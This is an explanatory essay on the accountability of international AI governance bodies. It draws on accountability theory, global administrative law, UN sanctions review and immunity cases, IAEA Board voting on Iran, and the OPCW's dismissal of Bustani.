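# Accountability of international AI bodies and multi-stakeholder boards

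## What it takes to hold an international body accountable

International AI bodies are the organizations, panels and boards through which governments, sometimes together with companies and civil society, study artificial intelligence or set rules for it across borders. Most of those that exist in late 2026 give advice and convene meetings. Some proposals would create a much more powerful agency that could inspect data centers and license or forbid the most capable models. Such an agency might license a model that turns out to be dangerous, or refuse a safe one because a powerful member wanted to protect its own industry. In a democracy, courts and parliament could correct a national regulator that did this, and voters could punish the government responsible. An international agency would be harder to correct. It has no electorate, and national courts often cannot hear a case against it because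 international organizations usually have immunity from lawsuits.

Governments may soon have to decide how to hold an international AI body accountable. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He said the framework should include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the plan was neither a treaty nor regulation (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*,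 2026), and the organizers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit's closing call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

A binding agency looks distant while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Still, 32 states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. Governments are discussing oversight of AI systems and the companies that make them, but they have not settled who would appoint the overseers or who could remove them.

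### Standard, information and sanction

The political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a relation in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. The party with that right, the account-holder, needs a standard, information and a sanction. Suppose the standard is a rule in an agency's charter that forbids it to license a model that has failed certain safety tests. A member government would need the test records to find out whether the staff had followed the rule, and some power to act on what it found, such as a vote to dismiss the agency's head.

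Both sides must also broadly accept the standard and the account-holder's right to apply it. If a large state forced an agency to rewrite an inspection report by threatening to cut off chip exports, it would be constraining the agency but not, in Grant and Keohane's terms, holding it to account.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union, Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions". Many ombudsmen and audit offices cannot punish anyone, but they get results by exposing failings, which leads parliaments to put pressure on ministers. Bovens does insist that some consequence be possible, because otherwise an official is only passing on information.

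The legal scholar Richard Stewart would reserve the word "accountability" for cases in which a specified account-holder has a right to demand an account and impose a penalty, which would exclude pressure from peers, markets and public opinion. Keohane (2006), in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*, replied that the two kinds of pressure lie on a continuum, according to how much the account-holder can do by giving or withholding resources. Formal powers are usually at the strong end, but Keohane pointed out that peer review and reputation hold tenured academics accountable more effectively than their supervisors or funders do. Keohane's approach seems better for comparing real bodies, because it leaves open whether a formal power has any force in practice.

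Keohane also warns in his memo against judging deliberation by its outcomes alone. Proposals from the European Commission nearly always pass unchanged, but that doesn't show the deliberation around them is empty, because the Commission presumably sounds out opinion first and puts forward only what will pass. An absence of sanctions is also hard to interpret. A board that has never dismissed an agency's head may be too weak to do so, or the head may have taken care never to give it cause.

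### Those who grant the power and those who live with it

People can claim the right to hold officials accountable either because they gave those officials their power or because the officials' decisions affect them. Grant and Keohane call these the delegation and participation models. Voters in a national election can make both claims, since they grant the power and also live under it. In international bodies, the people who grant power are different from the people who live under it. Governments created the World Bank, fund it and control its executive board, while poor people in borrowing countries live with its projects. The Bank would often behave differently if it answered to those people rather than to the US Treasury Secretary, and each side could sincerely call it unaccountable for answering to the other.

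Authority can be delegated strictly, to an agent, or loosely, to a trustee. An agent is expected to do what the principal would have done. A trustee has discretion, and is accountable for using it within the limits of its office and for the office's purposes. Judges are trustees, and part of their duty is to resist the people who appointed them when those people want them to misapply the law. An AI inspectorate would presumably have to be a trustee, because the states that set it up would include the states it inspects.

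The participation model is hard to apply when a decision affects very many people. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough to earn a say, everyone who buys gasoline could join the deliberations of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC. A decision to license a widely used AI model would affect a large part of humanity, and no global electorate exists to represent it. Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, argues that specialized bodies cannot consider everyone they affect, but that the claim to a hearing grows with the harm and is strongest where a decision seriously injures an identifiable group.

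Stewart's examples show that international bodies can treat such groups very badly even when member states are attentive. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti through poor sanitation, about eight thousand Haitians died, and in 2013 the UN refused to compensate the victims, who had no power over it comparable to that of the states supervising it throughout. In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made a similar but milder complaint that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them.

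### Seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics.

| Mechanism | Account-holder | What it can cost | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organization | A subordinate's career prospects | The UN Secretary-General's authority |
| Supervisory | States | Freedom of action; the executive head's job | Executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
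| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | Withholding of UN dues |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Access to capital, or its price | Capital markets refusing to finance developing countries in a crisis |
| Peer | Similar organizations | The cooperation of others | A marine certification body's check on Greenpeace's claims against Shell |
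| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and influence | Damage to US "soft power" from acting alone |

Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely mainly on delegation, and the other three rely on forms of participation, although legal accountability also allows participation when citizens can sue. The seven would not constrain an AI agency equally. Markets would have little influence over it if it neither borrowed money nor sold anything. Fiscal pressure would work for the largest contributors but hardly at all for a small contributor such as Barbados. Peer pressure could matter more than it first appears, because national AI safety institutes might stop relying on an agency whose tests they no longer trusted.

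Grant and Keohane conclude that multilateral organizations are generally more accountable than companies, campaign groups or nondemocratic states, but see a problem in their being accountable mainly to powerful governments. They support this ranking with argument and examples, and cite only one systematic comparison. In it, the One World Trust rated five multilateral organizations, six firms and seven nongovernmental organizations on eight criteria and found no significant difference among the types. The ranking therefore remains unproven, but the study does not refute it, because it covered matters such as complaint procedures and access to information, which are easier to score than whether anyone has ever lost a job.

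More accountability can also make a body worse at its work. Grant and Keohane suggest that after years of criticism for building big dams, the World Bank was likely to avoid even the dams that would have done good. Similarly, an AI agency blamed for every license that went wrong, but never for refusing a beneficial model, would learn to refuse too many licenses.

### What accountability is not

People mistake independence, transparency, participation and control for accountability. Officials are independent if no one can instruct them when they make a decision, but they may still have to answer for it afterwards, as a judge who can be impeached does. World Bank officials have been accountable while having little independence. According to Grant and Keohane, senior officials who severely antagonized the US government, such as the chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign.

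Transparency gives an account-holder information to use, but information can be public without anyone in particular reading it. Dutch school inspectors publish their reports online, where any parent can compare schools. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, although school principals increasingly felt obliged to explain themselves.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance offers participation without accountability. UN News (2025) described it as a shared space for governments, industry, civil society and scientists to exchange practices. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Attending let them speak but gave them no power to penalize anyone. By contrast, Grant and Keohane note that the International Criminal Court holds individuals to account without any participatory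 element.

Control is the broadest of these ideas, because it includes orders given in advance. An agency's board would be exercising control if it had to approve every inspection beforehand, whereas its power to dismiss the chief inspector over a botched one would be a form of accountability. Grant and Keohane likewise treat a US president's veto as control and impeachment as accountability. Bovens, less strictly, counts a power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences, which makes sense where the body has first had to explain the decision to those who may block it. A sanction imposed afterwards can still affect the decision itself, because officials may decide differently if they expect to answer for it.

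### Legal forms and organs

A body's legal form largely determines who can hold it to account. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury et al., 2006) includes formal intergovernmental bodies, informal networks, public-private hybrids and some private bodies among those that administer global rules. For AI, governments and others have four main options.

States can use a treaty to create an organization with its own legal personality. Examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement governments signed in Shanghai in July 2026. The member states are the ones entitled to hold such an organization to account, but only within the powers the treaty gives them, and they must amend the treaty to change those powers.

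The UN General Assembly can set up a subsidiary organ by resolution, without a new treaty that states would have to ratify. It created the UN's scientific panel on AI this way in August 2025. It can also change or end such a body by resolution.

Founders can set up a private non-profit without governments by incorporating it under the law of one country, whose courts can normally hear cases against it. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is a California corporation with a multi-stakeholder board, meaning one whose members come from, or are chosen by, companies, technical experts, civil society or users. Governments have only as much influence over such a body as its bylaws and local law allow.

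Regulators can also work together through informal networks. The Basel Committee, in which central bankers and bank supervisors agree on standards that each then carries out at home, has no founding treaty and no separate legal personality. Grant and Keohane find the checks on such networks quite weak, because it is often unclear who delegated power to them and the public does not take part. Members may restrain one another when their interests differ, but they may collude against outsiders when their interests coincide.

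A treaty organization usually has a plenary of all its members, a smaller board that takes decisions between the plenary's meetings, and a secretariat of permanent staff under an executive head. At the IAEA these are the General Conference, the Board of Governors, and the Secretariat under the Director General. The other forms have only some of these organs.

The division of labor creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose an AI agency licenses a model that then causes a disaster. Technicians ran the tests, the executive head recommended approval, the board voted for it, and the plenary had kept the testing budget small. An account-holder could blame the organization as a whole, make the executive head answer for everyone below, or try to establish what each person did. Grant and Keohane argue that people judge their representatives better from a distance, because those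 judging are then not implicated in the decisions. A board that votes on each license lacks that distance, since it would have to review its own decision.

### Putting a mechanism to the test

The value of an accountability mechanism depends on who can start it, what information those holding the body to account can get, what they can impose and who can block it. In 2001, for example, the UN Security Council added two Swedes and Al-Barakaat to its list of suspected terrorist financiers, whose assets states must freeze. Al-Barakaat was a money-transfer network and, according to Stewart, the largest employer in Somalia. After the listing, tens of thousands of Somalis lost access to money from relatives abroad. Listed people had no procedural rights, could not start a review and learned that the Council was considering them only after it had decided. Sweden petitioned the United States on its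 citizens' behalf, and the two Swedes came off the list in 2002, after Washington and the Council agreed. The committee that kept the list worked by consensus, so one member's refusal could have left them on it. If an AI agency banned a model under similar rules, the developer would need a government to take up its case, and another government could still block it.

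## Global administrative law and the immunity of international organizations

The Swedish citizens on the UN sanctions list got no hearing, no reasons and no appeal. A national agency that revoked someone's license would normally have to provide all three under administrative law, the branch of law that governs how public officials make decisions. Kingsbury et al. argue that international bodies are beginning to have the same duties, and they call the emerging rules global administrative law.

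### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from the observation that international bodies do much the same work as government departments, such as writing detailed rules, deciding individual cases and supervising compliance. Kingsbury et al. treat any such decision as administration unless it makes a treaty or simply settles a dispute between parties. Many international lawyers reply that only states, and perhaps the European Union, administer anything, and that international bodies just help states coordinate. But the UN refugee agency decides whether particular people are refugees, and its decisions apply to them directly, without a government acting in between.

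The next premise is that under national law, officials who infringe someone's rights, for instance by imposing a sanction or denying a required license, generally owe that person a hearing, specific reasons and review by an independent body. They also owe some transparency, since people can hardly contest a decision without information about it. If it makes no difference to the injured person whether the officials are national or international, international officials owe the same.

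One could accept both premises and still think this unnecessary, because international bodies answer to governments, which answer to their own voters and courts. Kingsbury et al. reply that some of these bodies have too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. The premise about rights is harder to defend, because it assumes that states broadly agree on what rights people have. In arms control, states have traditionally agreed on little and kept implementation in their own hands, and AI may turn out to be similar. A less demanding justification would still apply in such a field, and the United States and China could both accept it. States that delegate power to a body want its staff to stay within the limits of the delegation, and review helps to keep them there.

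Kingsbury et al. distinguish five types of global administration, which often overlap in practice.

| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International | Formal organizations of governments | Security Council committees that list people for sanctions |
| Network | National officials cooperating informally | The Basel Committee |
| Distributed | National regulators carrying out an international regime | Environmental regulators implementing agreements on greenhouse gases |
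| Hybrid | Governments and private actors together | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards |
| Private | Companies, campaign groups or standards bodies | The International Organization for Standardization |

They classed ICANN as a hybrid because governments had gained considerable influence over what began as a non-governmental body. The procedural protection people get has little to do with how official the body is. Under the world anti-doping code, an athlete accused of taking a banned substance gets a hearing, a written decision with reasons and an appeal to a sports court. In the early 2000s, this private regime gave suspected dopers more procedural protection than the Security Council gave people suspected of financing terrorism.

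### Whether it is law, and whose

These principles probably do not bind anyone yet. Treaties seldom deal with administrative procedure, and those that do usually bind states. Customary international law comes mainly from what states do, and the "general principles" that courts sometimes apply require wide agreement among legal systems. Kingsbury (2005), in *The Administrative Law Frontier in Global Governance*, places the new rules in a *jus gentium*, a common law that grows out of the practice of many kinds of actor rather than agreements between states. Kingsbury et al. acknowledge that this leaves open whose practice counts and how much of it makes a rule. The objection is strong against the claim that existing bodies owe the public a hearing, but it matters much less for a body that does not exist yet, because the founders can write the duties into its charter.

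Chimni (2005) argues more radically, in *Co-option and Resistance*, that fair procedure can make unjust rules look legitimate. The example is a trade dispute in which the United States had barred imports of shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. The appeals body of the World Trade Organization faulted the United States for giving those countries no formal chance to be heard. Kingsbury et al. treat the ruling as a breakthrough for due process, but Chimni reads it as requiring the United States only to negotiate, not to reach an agreement. Chimni quotes the legal scholar Greg Shaffer, who noted that the State Department revised its procedures and went on requiring shrimpers in developing countries to fit the American-mandated device. An AI agency could likewise give a Kenyan developer a hearing and full reasons, then refuse the license under a safety standard that only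 the richest companies could afford to meet.

Nico Krisch, who co-wrote the original thesis, concedes the risk of legitimizing illegitimate institutions in *Global administrative law and the constitutional ambition* (2009). He still thinks the limited approach is worthwhile because it lets people work on urgent questions without first agreeing on a grand constitutional design. Chimni doesn't reject procedure outright either. Most people in India cannot realistically challenge an official decision in court, but administrative law has sometimes helped them when they had a role in the decision-making, support from organized groups and a legal right to information. At the international level, poor countries also need money and technical help to make much use of a committee seat.

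Harlow (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, doubts that universal principles can be found and does not especially want them. She regards administrative law as primarily a Western construct that protects Western interests, and fears that tribunals will turn political questions into legal ones. Xavier adds that settlers in places like North America used domestic administrative law to further colonization. Kingsbury et al. admit that their models are European and American, but suggest that societies with different values might agree on similar institutions for their own reasons. The sanctions list gives their suggestion some support, because Al-Barakaat's customers, who were mostly Somalis, suffered from the lack of procedure in a system where US agreement mattered most.

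### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In October 2001 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Al-Qaida. The European Union then froze his assets through a regulation that copied the listing. Kadi could not sue the Council in any court, so he challenged the regulation.

The EU's Court of First Instance dismissed Kadi's case in 2005. It reasoned that reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the UN Security Council decision behind it, and that it could review such a decision only for violations of the most fundamental rules of international law. In *Kadi and Al Barakaat* (2008), the European Court of Justice disagreed. It reviewed the regulation purely as EU law and left the UN listing untouched. No one had told Kadi, or the Swedish foundation that sued alongside him, the evidence against them, so they could not defend themselves.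 The court annulled the regulation as it applied to them but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his comments and kept his assets frozen. Chimni had warned of something very close to this. The EU's General Court struck down the new measure in 2010. By 2013 the judges required evidence as well as fair procedure, and the Court of Justice upheld the result because the authorities had produced no evidence to substantiate the allegations.

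After the rulings, the UN Charter obliged European governments to freeze assets that EU law required them to release. Krisch (2006), in *The Pluralism of Global Administrative Law*, expects such conflicts because national, international and cosmopolitan constituencies each claim to be the one that global bodies should answer to. Krisch prefers this disorder to a fixed hierarchy, arguing that none of these constituencies has a fully legitimate claim to come first. The disorder probably did some good in Kadi's case. The Council relied on governments to enforce its list, so it had a reason to improve its procedures if courts would keep striking down that enforcement. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first judgment, it created an independent Ombudsperson. According to the United Nations, listed people and organizations can apply to this official directly, without finding a government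 to speak for them.

The Ombudsperson at first gathered information and reported to the sanctions committee, which still had to agree unanimously to remove a name. In June 2011 the Security Council made removal the default when the Ombudsperson recommends it. The name now comes off after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. Neither had happened by the time the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, left in 2015. A single government can therefore no longer block a removal just by objecting in committee. Kadi came off the list after an Ombudsperson review in October 2012, eleven years after he was listed.

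According to the United Nations (2024), the committee had decided 102 cases through the full process by September 2024, granting 71 requests and denying 31. The Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now, and some people will have cut their ties with terrorists since they were listed, so not all 71 listings were necessarily mistakes. Still, the figures suggest that many names would have stayed on the list for no good reason if nobody had reviewed them. The success rate has fallen, perhaps because the people with the best cases applied first. The United Nations (2021) had counted 62 requests granted and 22 denied by early 2021, so only half of the 18 cases decided after that succeeded.

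The Ombudsperson's office remains weaker than a court. It depends on governments for intelligence they may not want to share, and the Council can overrule it. It covers only the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. People on most other UN lists must go to a Focal Point, an office with a more limited role. The mandate runs until 17 June 2027, but the current Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum of Malaysia, must leave by 13 February, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). A late appointment would do damage. After an earlier Ombudsperson left in August 2017, the post was empty for almost a year.

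### Why organizations are immune

Kadi could challenge the Security Council's decision only indirectly because the UN is immune from suit. The UN Charter grants it the immunities necessary for its purposes, and a 1946 convention protects it from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that protection. The usual justification for immunity is that it protects an organization's independence. Without it, a host country could use its courts to pressure the organization or seize its funds, and courts in different countries could give it contradictory orders. An AI inspectorate based in the same country as a leading AI company would have good reason to worry that the company would sue it in local courts that favor the company.

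Other organizations get their immunity from their own treaties, agreements with host countries or national statutes, so its extent varies. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), for example, the US Supreme Court held that one American statute gives organizations only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over many commercial activities. The European Court of Human Rights opened another way to challenge immunity in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), after German courts refused to hear two contract workers' labor claim against the European Space Agency. The human rights court accepted the refusal, partly because it found that the workers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. Kingsbury et al. point out that this puts pressure on organizations to set up remedies of their own.

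Most organizations have remedies for their staff, often through independent tribunals. José Bustani was dismissed as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate after clashes with the United States over inspections, and in 2003 he won part of his case before the International Labour Organization's tribunal. Outsiders rarely have comparable remedies.

### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti's cholera victims were outsiders of this kind. The 1946 convention requires the UN to provide appropriate ways of settling private-law claims against it, and the UN's agreement with Haiti on the peacekeeping mission provided for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. The UN refused the victims' claims in 2013, saying that considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

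The victims sued in New York. In *Georges v. United Nations*, they argued that the UN could not claim the convention's protection while ignoring its duty to offer a settlement. A district court dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016 that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had fulfilled that duty. Other victims argued unsuccessfully in *LaVenture v. United Nations* that the UN had waived its immunity by accepting liability for its peacekeepers' actions.

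The victims never got a ruling on what the UN owed them, and publicity achieved more than the courts did. In December 2016, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized and proposed a plan of about $400 million to fight cholera and help those affected. The plan relied on voluntary contributions, and governments gave only a small fraction of the money.

Kadi succeeded where the Haitians failed mainly because the Security Council needed governments to freeze his assets, so a court could annul the European regulation that put the freeze into effect. The peacekeepers acted for the UN directly, which left the people who fell ill with no similar measure to challenge. The same difference could matter for AI. If an agency banned a model and relied on member states to enforce the ban, the developer could challenge the enforcement in those states' courts. But if the agency could remotely disable the chips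 running the model, the developer might only be able to challenge the agency itself.

An organization with immunity can still be legally responsible for wrongdoing. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under these articles, an organization is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must make full reparation for the injury. Its members must take appropriate steps to give it the means to do so, but they are not normally liable for membership alone.

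The articles have had little practical effect. The General Assembly took note of them without turning them into a treaty, and the Commission itself acknowledged that many of them rest on limited practice. They create no court and leave immunity intact. The International Court of Justice cannot hear contentious cases against international organizations, because only states can be parties to them. The articles mostly deal with claims by states and other organizations. They preserve any rights that individuals may have but give individuals no way to enforce those rights. Haiti's government might have used the articles to press a claim on the victims' behalf, but a government that depends on UN help has obvious reasons not to do so.

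### Refusing a license or ordering a shutdown

Before refusing a license, an AI agency that followed these principles would tell the developer which tests the model had failed and let the developer see and dispute the results. It would then give written reasons that answered the developer's main arguments. Outside reviewers would need access to the evidence and the power to overturn the refusal. At a minimum, they would need to be able, like the Ombudsperson, to make a recommendation that took effect unless the agency's board unanimously rejected it. Proportionality, which Kingsbury et al. list as a possible further requirement, would oblige the agency to consider milder measures, such as licensing the model with its most dangerous capability removed.

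The agency might sometimes have to order a shutdown before holding a hearing. In its 2008 Kadi judgment, the European Court of Justice accepted that warning people before first freezing their assets would defeat the purpose, since they could move the money. A developer with advance notice might similarly copy a dangerous model elsewhere. The agency could then act first, but it would owe the developer reasons and a prompt review afterwards. The order should lapse if the review did not take place by a fixed date, because a delay like the eleven years Kadi spent on the sanctions list would ruin most AI companies.

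Secrecy would be harder to handle. National law often sets lower standards for security matters, and an agency could hardly publish instructions for making a model help with a biological weapon. In 2013 the Court of Justice allowed authorities to withhold sensitive evidence from Kadi if they had good grounds, but it required judges to decide whether they did. An AI agency's reviewers would need the same authority, along with the security clearance and technical skill to use it.

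The agency's decisions also affect people other than the developer. A hospital might depend on a model that the agency shuts down, and people might be injured by one it wrongly approved. Kingsbury et al. leave room for such third parties to have rights, though an agency could not hold a hearing for every user of a popular model. It could invite comments from the groups most seriously affected and open a claims procedure to those it injured. The founders would have to set up and fund that procedure before the agency issued its first license, because Haiti's claims commission was agreed on paper but never set up.

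## How member states control the IAEA

An international organization's member governments have powers over it that Haiti's cholera victims lacked. They sit on its governing bodies, read its confidential reports and vote on its budget and leadership. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked this way since 1957, and people who propose an AI inspectorate often use it as their model. Under a system called safeguards, the Agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments control the Agency mainly through its 35-seat Board of Governors, whose members are states rather than individual experts.

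### Who sits on the Board

Under the Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, states join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute also divides the world into eight regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any region that has none of the ten. This normally adds three members, for a total of 13. The General Conference, where each of the roughly 180 member states has one vote, elects the other 22. Twenty of these seats are reserved for particular regions, with five for Latin America and one for the Far East. The remaining two move among groups of regions in Africa and Asia.

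Elected members serve for two years and cannot return immediately to the same kind of seat. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again every year, and they vote on those designations. If the 13 designated members agree, they need only five elected members for a majority of the Board. The other 167 or so states compete for about 11 vacancies a year, so on average each gets a two-year term about once every fifteen years.

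Delegations objected to this arrangement while they were drafting it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations from the Agency's archives. Some participants openly called the designated places "permanent seats". India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, replied that the Agency could not exist without the producers' contributions. Egypt suggested that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, but the Statute contains no measure of how advanced a country is.

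Changing the Board's composition requires an amendment approved by two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference and then ratified by two-thirds of all members. In 1984 members adopted an amendment that made room for China among the designated states, and it took effect in 1990. Mayhew reports that a 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board was still not in force in 2026. The delay preserves the advantage of the Board's existing members, but inertia may explain it as well as obstruction does, since about 120 governments have to complete their own ratification procedures.

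Many of the states that helped draft the IAEA's Statute wanted the General Conference to rank above the Board, but it got little power to make decisions. It can discuss anything, it approves the choice of Director General, and it can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute. It can send a budget back to the Board with recommendations but cannot rewrite it. On most other matters it can only make recommendations, unless the Board refers a decision to it. The Board is therefore the main body that holds the agency to account from month to month.

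### Majorities, abstentions and blocking minorities

Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, so a tied proposal fails. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, as does the appointment of the Director General under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*. Governors who abstain are counted as not voting, but they still count toward the quorum of 24.

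A budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 35 governors vote, that means 24 votes, so any 12 governors can block it. The 13 designated members could therefore block a budget on their own, while the 22 elected members would need at least two designated members to vote with them to pass one. Abstentions lower the number needed to block, so if ten governors abstained, nine votes against would be enough.

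The budget then needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where about 60 governments could block it if everyone voted. Poorer members could coordinate to do so, but the twelve governments needed to block a budget on the Board can organize far more easily. The two-thirds rule protects large contributors from a majority that wants to spend their money, but it also lets a small group deny the inspectors money that most members want them to have.

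The Board needs only a simple majority to find that a country has broken its safeguards obligations. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the country to remedy it and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

If all 35 members vote, such a finding needs 18 votes. Every two abstentions reduce that number by one. In June 2025, 11 members abstained and two had no vote, so 12 votes would have been enough. In theory, a resolution could pass by one vote to none if every other member present abstained.

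### The votes on Iran

The Board has voted on Iran's nuclear program many times. These six votes cover the Board's two findings of non-compliance and what followed each.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
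| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | Demanded information on uranium and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Told Iran to declare its uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Abstentions reduced the number of votes each resolution needed but never decided the result. Every resolution won at least 19 votes, enough to pass even if all the abstaining governments had voted against it. If the Board had required two-thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, only the report of February 2006, which Russia and China supported, would have passed.

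In June 2025, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against an IAEA Board resolution on Iran, while India, Brazil and South Africa were among those abstaining. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the Agency under a law it enacted in July. Iran and the Agency reached an agreement in September on resuming inspections, but Iran canceled it after the November resolution (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (JURIST, 2025) names Niger as the third country to oppose the November resolution.

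Support grew to 21 votes in June 2026, when the Board did not let Venezuela take part, according to Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). Members that fall two years behind on their dues normally lose their vote. By September, support had reached 23 votes. The Board had the same members from November 2025 until the September vote, so the increase must have come from governments that stopped abstaining. They may have lost patience as Iran continued to keep inspectors out, or the United States and its allies may have lobbied them harder.

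In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the governments behind the September resolution argued that the Statute obliged the Board to report Iran and that the Board had repeatedly put this off since June 2025. The Statute supports their claim about the duty but sets no deadline, so a majority could wait fifteen months while diplomacy and war continued.

The report has achieved little so far. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any measure there. After the 2006 report, by contrast, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused.

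In November 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran still had not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes a confidential report that the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect.

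### Appointing and directing the Director General

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. Since the appointment needs two-thirds of the votes cast, a dozen governments on the Board can block a candidate. The Statute sets no term limit, so a Director General who wants another term has a reason to keep most of the Board satisfied. In 2005 the United States tried to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term after disagreements over Iraq and Iran, but it found too little support and gave up.

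During each term, the Director General is "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board", so the Board can give orders in advance. The Director General must urgently tell the Board about anything that may require its intervention, and any member of the Board can call a meeting.

The Statute also forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from anyone outside the Agency, and members promise not to try to influence them. No single government may tell the Director General which site to inspect, even if it pays more than any other. The rule gives much less protection against a majority of the Board, which is part of the Agency. Eighteen governments voting together there may be able to give that instruction.

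The Statute has no clause on removing a Director General. It lets the Board make rules for dismissing staff, but it is unclear whether the Director General, who heads the staff, counts as staff. The omission could mean that those who appoint the Director General can also dismiss them, or that the Director General is guaranteed a full four-year term. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had to deal with the same omission in 2002.

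### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has a Conference of all its member states, a smaller Executive Council and a Director-General who serves for four years. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first head. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005.

In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to call on the Director-General, José Bustani, to resign. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members and failed, with 17 in favour, five against and 18 abstaining. The United States then called for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

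Opinion among governments may have differed less between the Council and the Conference than the two results suggest. In the Council, 17 of the 40 governments that took part in the vote supported the motion against Bustani, as did 48 of 98 in the Conference. But the Conference needed two-thirds of only the votes cast, so abstentions there no longer helped him, and he would have kept his job under the Council's rule.

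The United States accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani believed the United States wanted to remove him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have sent his inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. He said the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The Conference's decision gave no specific reason beyond a "lack of confidence" that put the organization in jeopardy.

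Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because Bustani was not an ordinary staff member and the Conference had made a political decision. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political, and that the Conference, like any other employer, must respect the official's contract.

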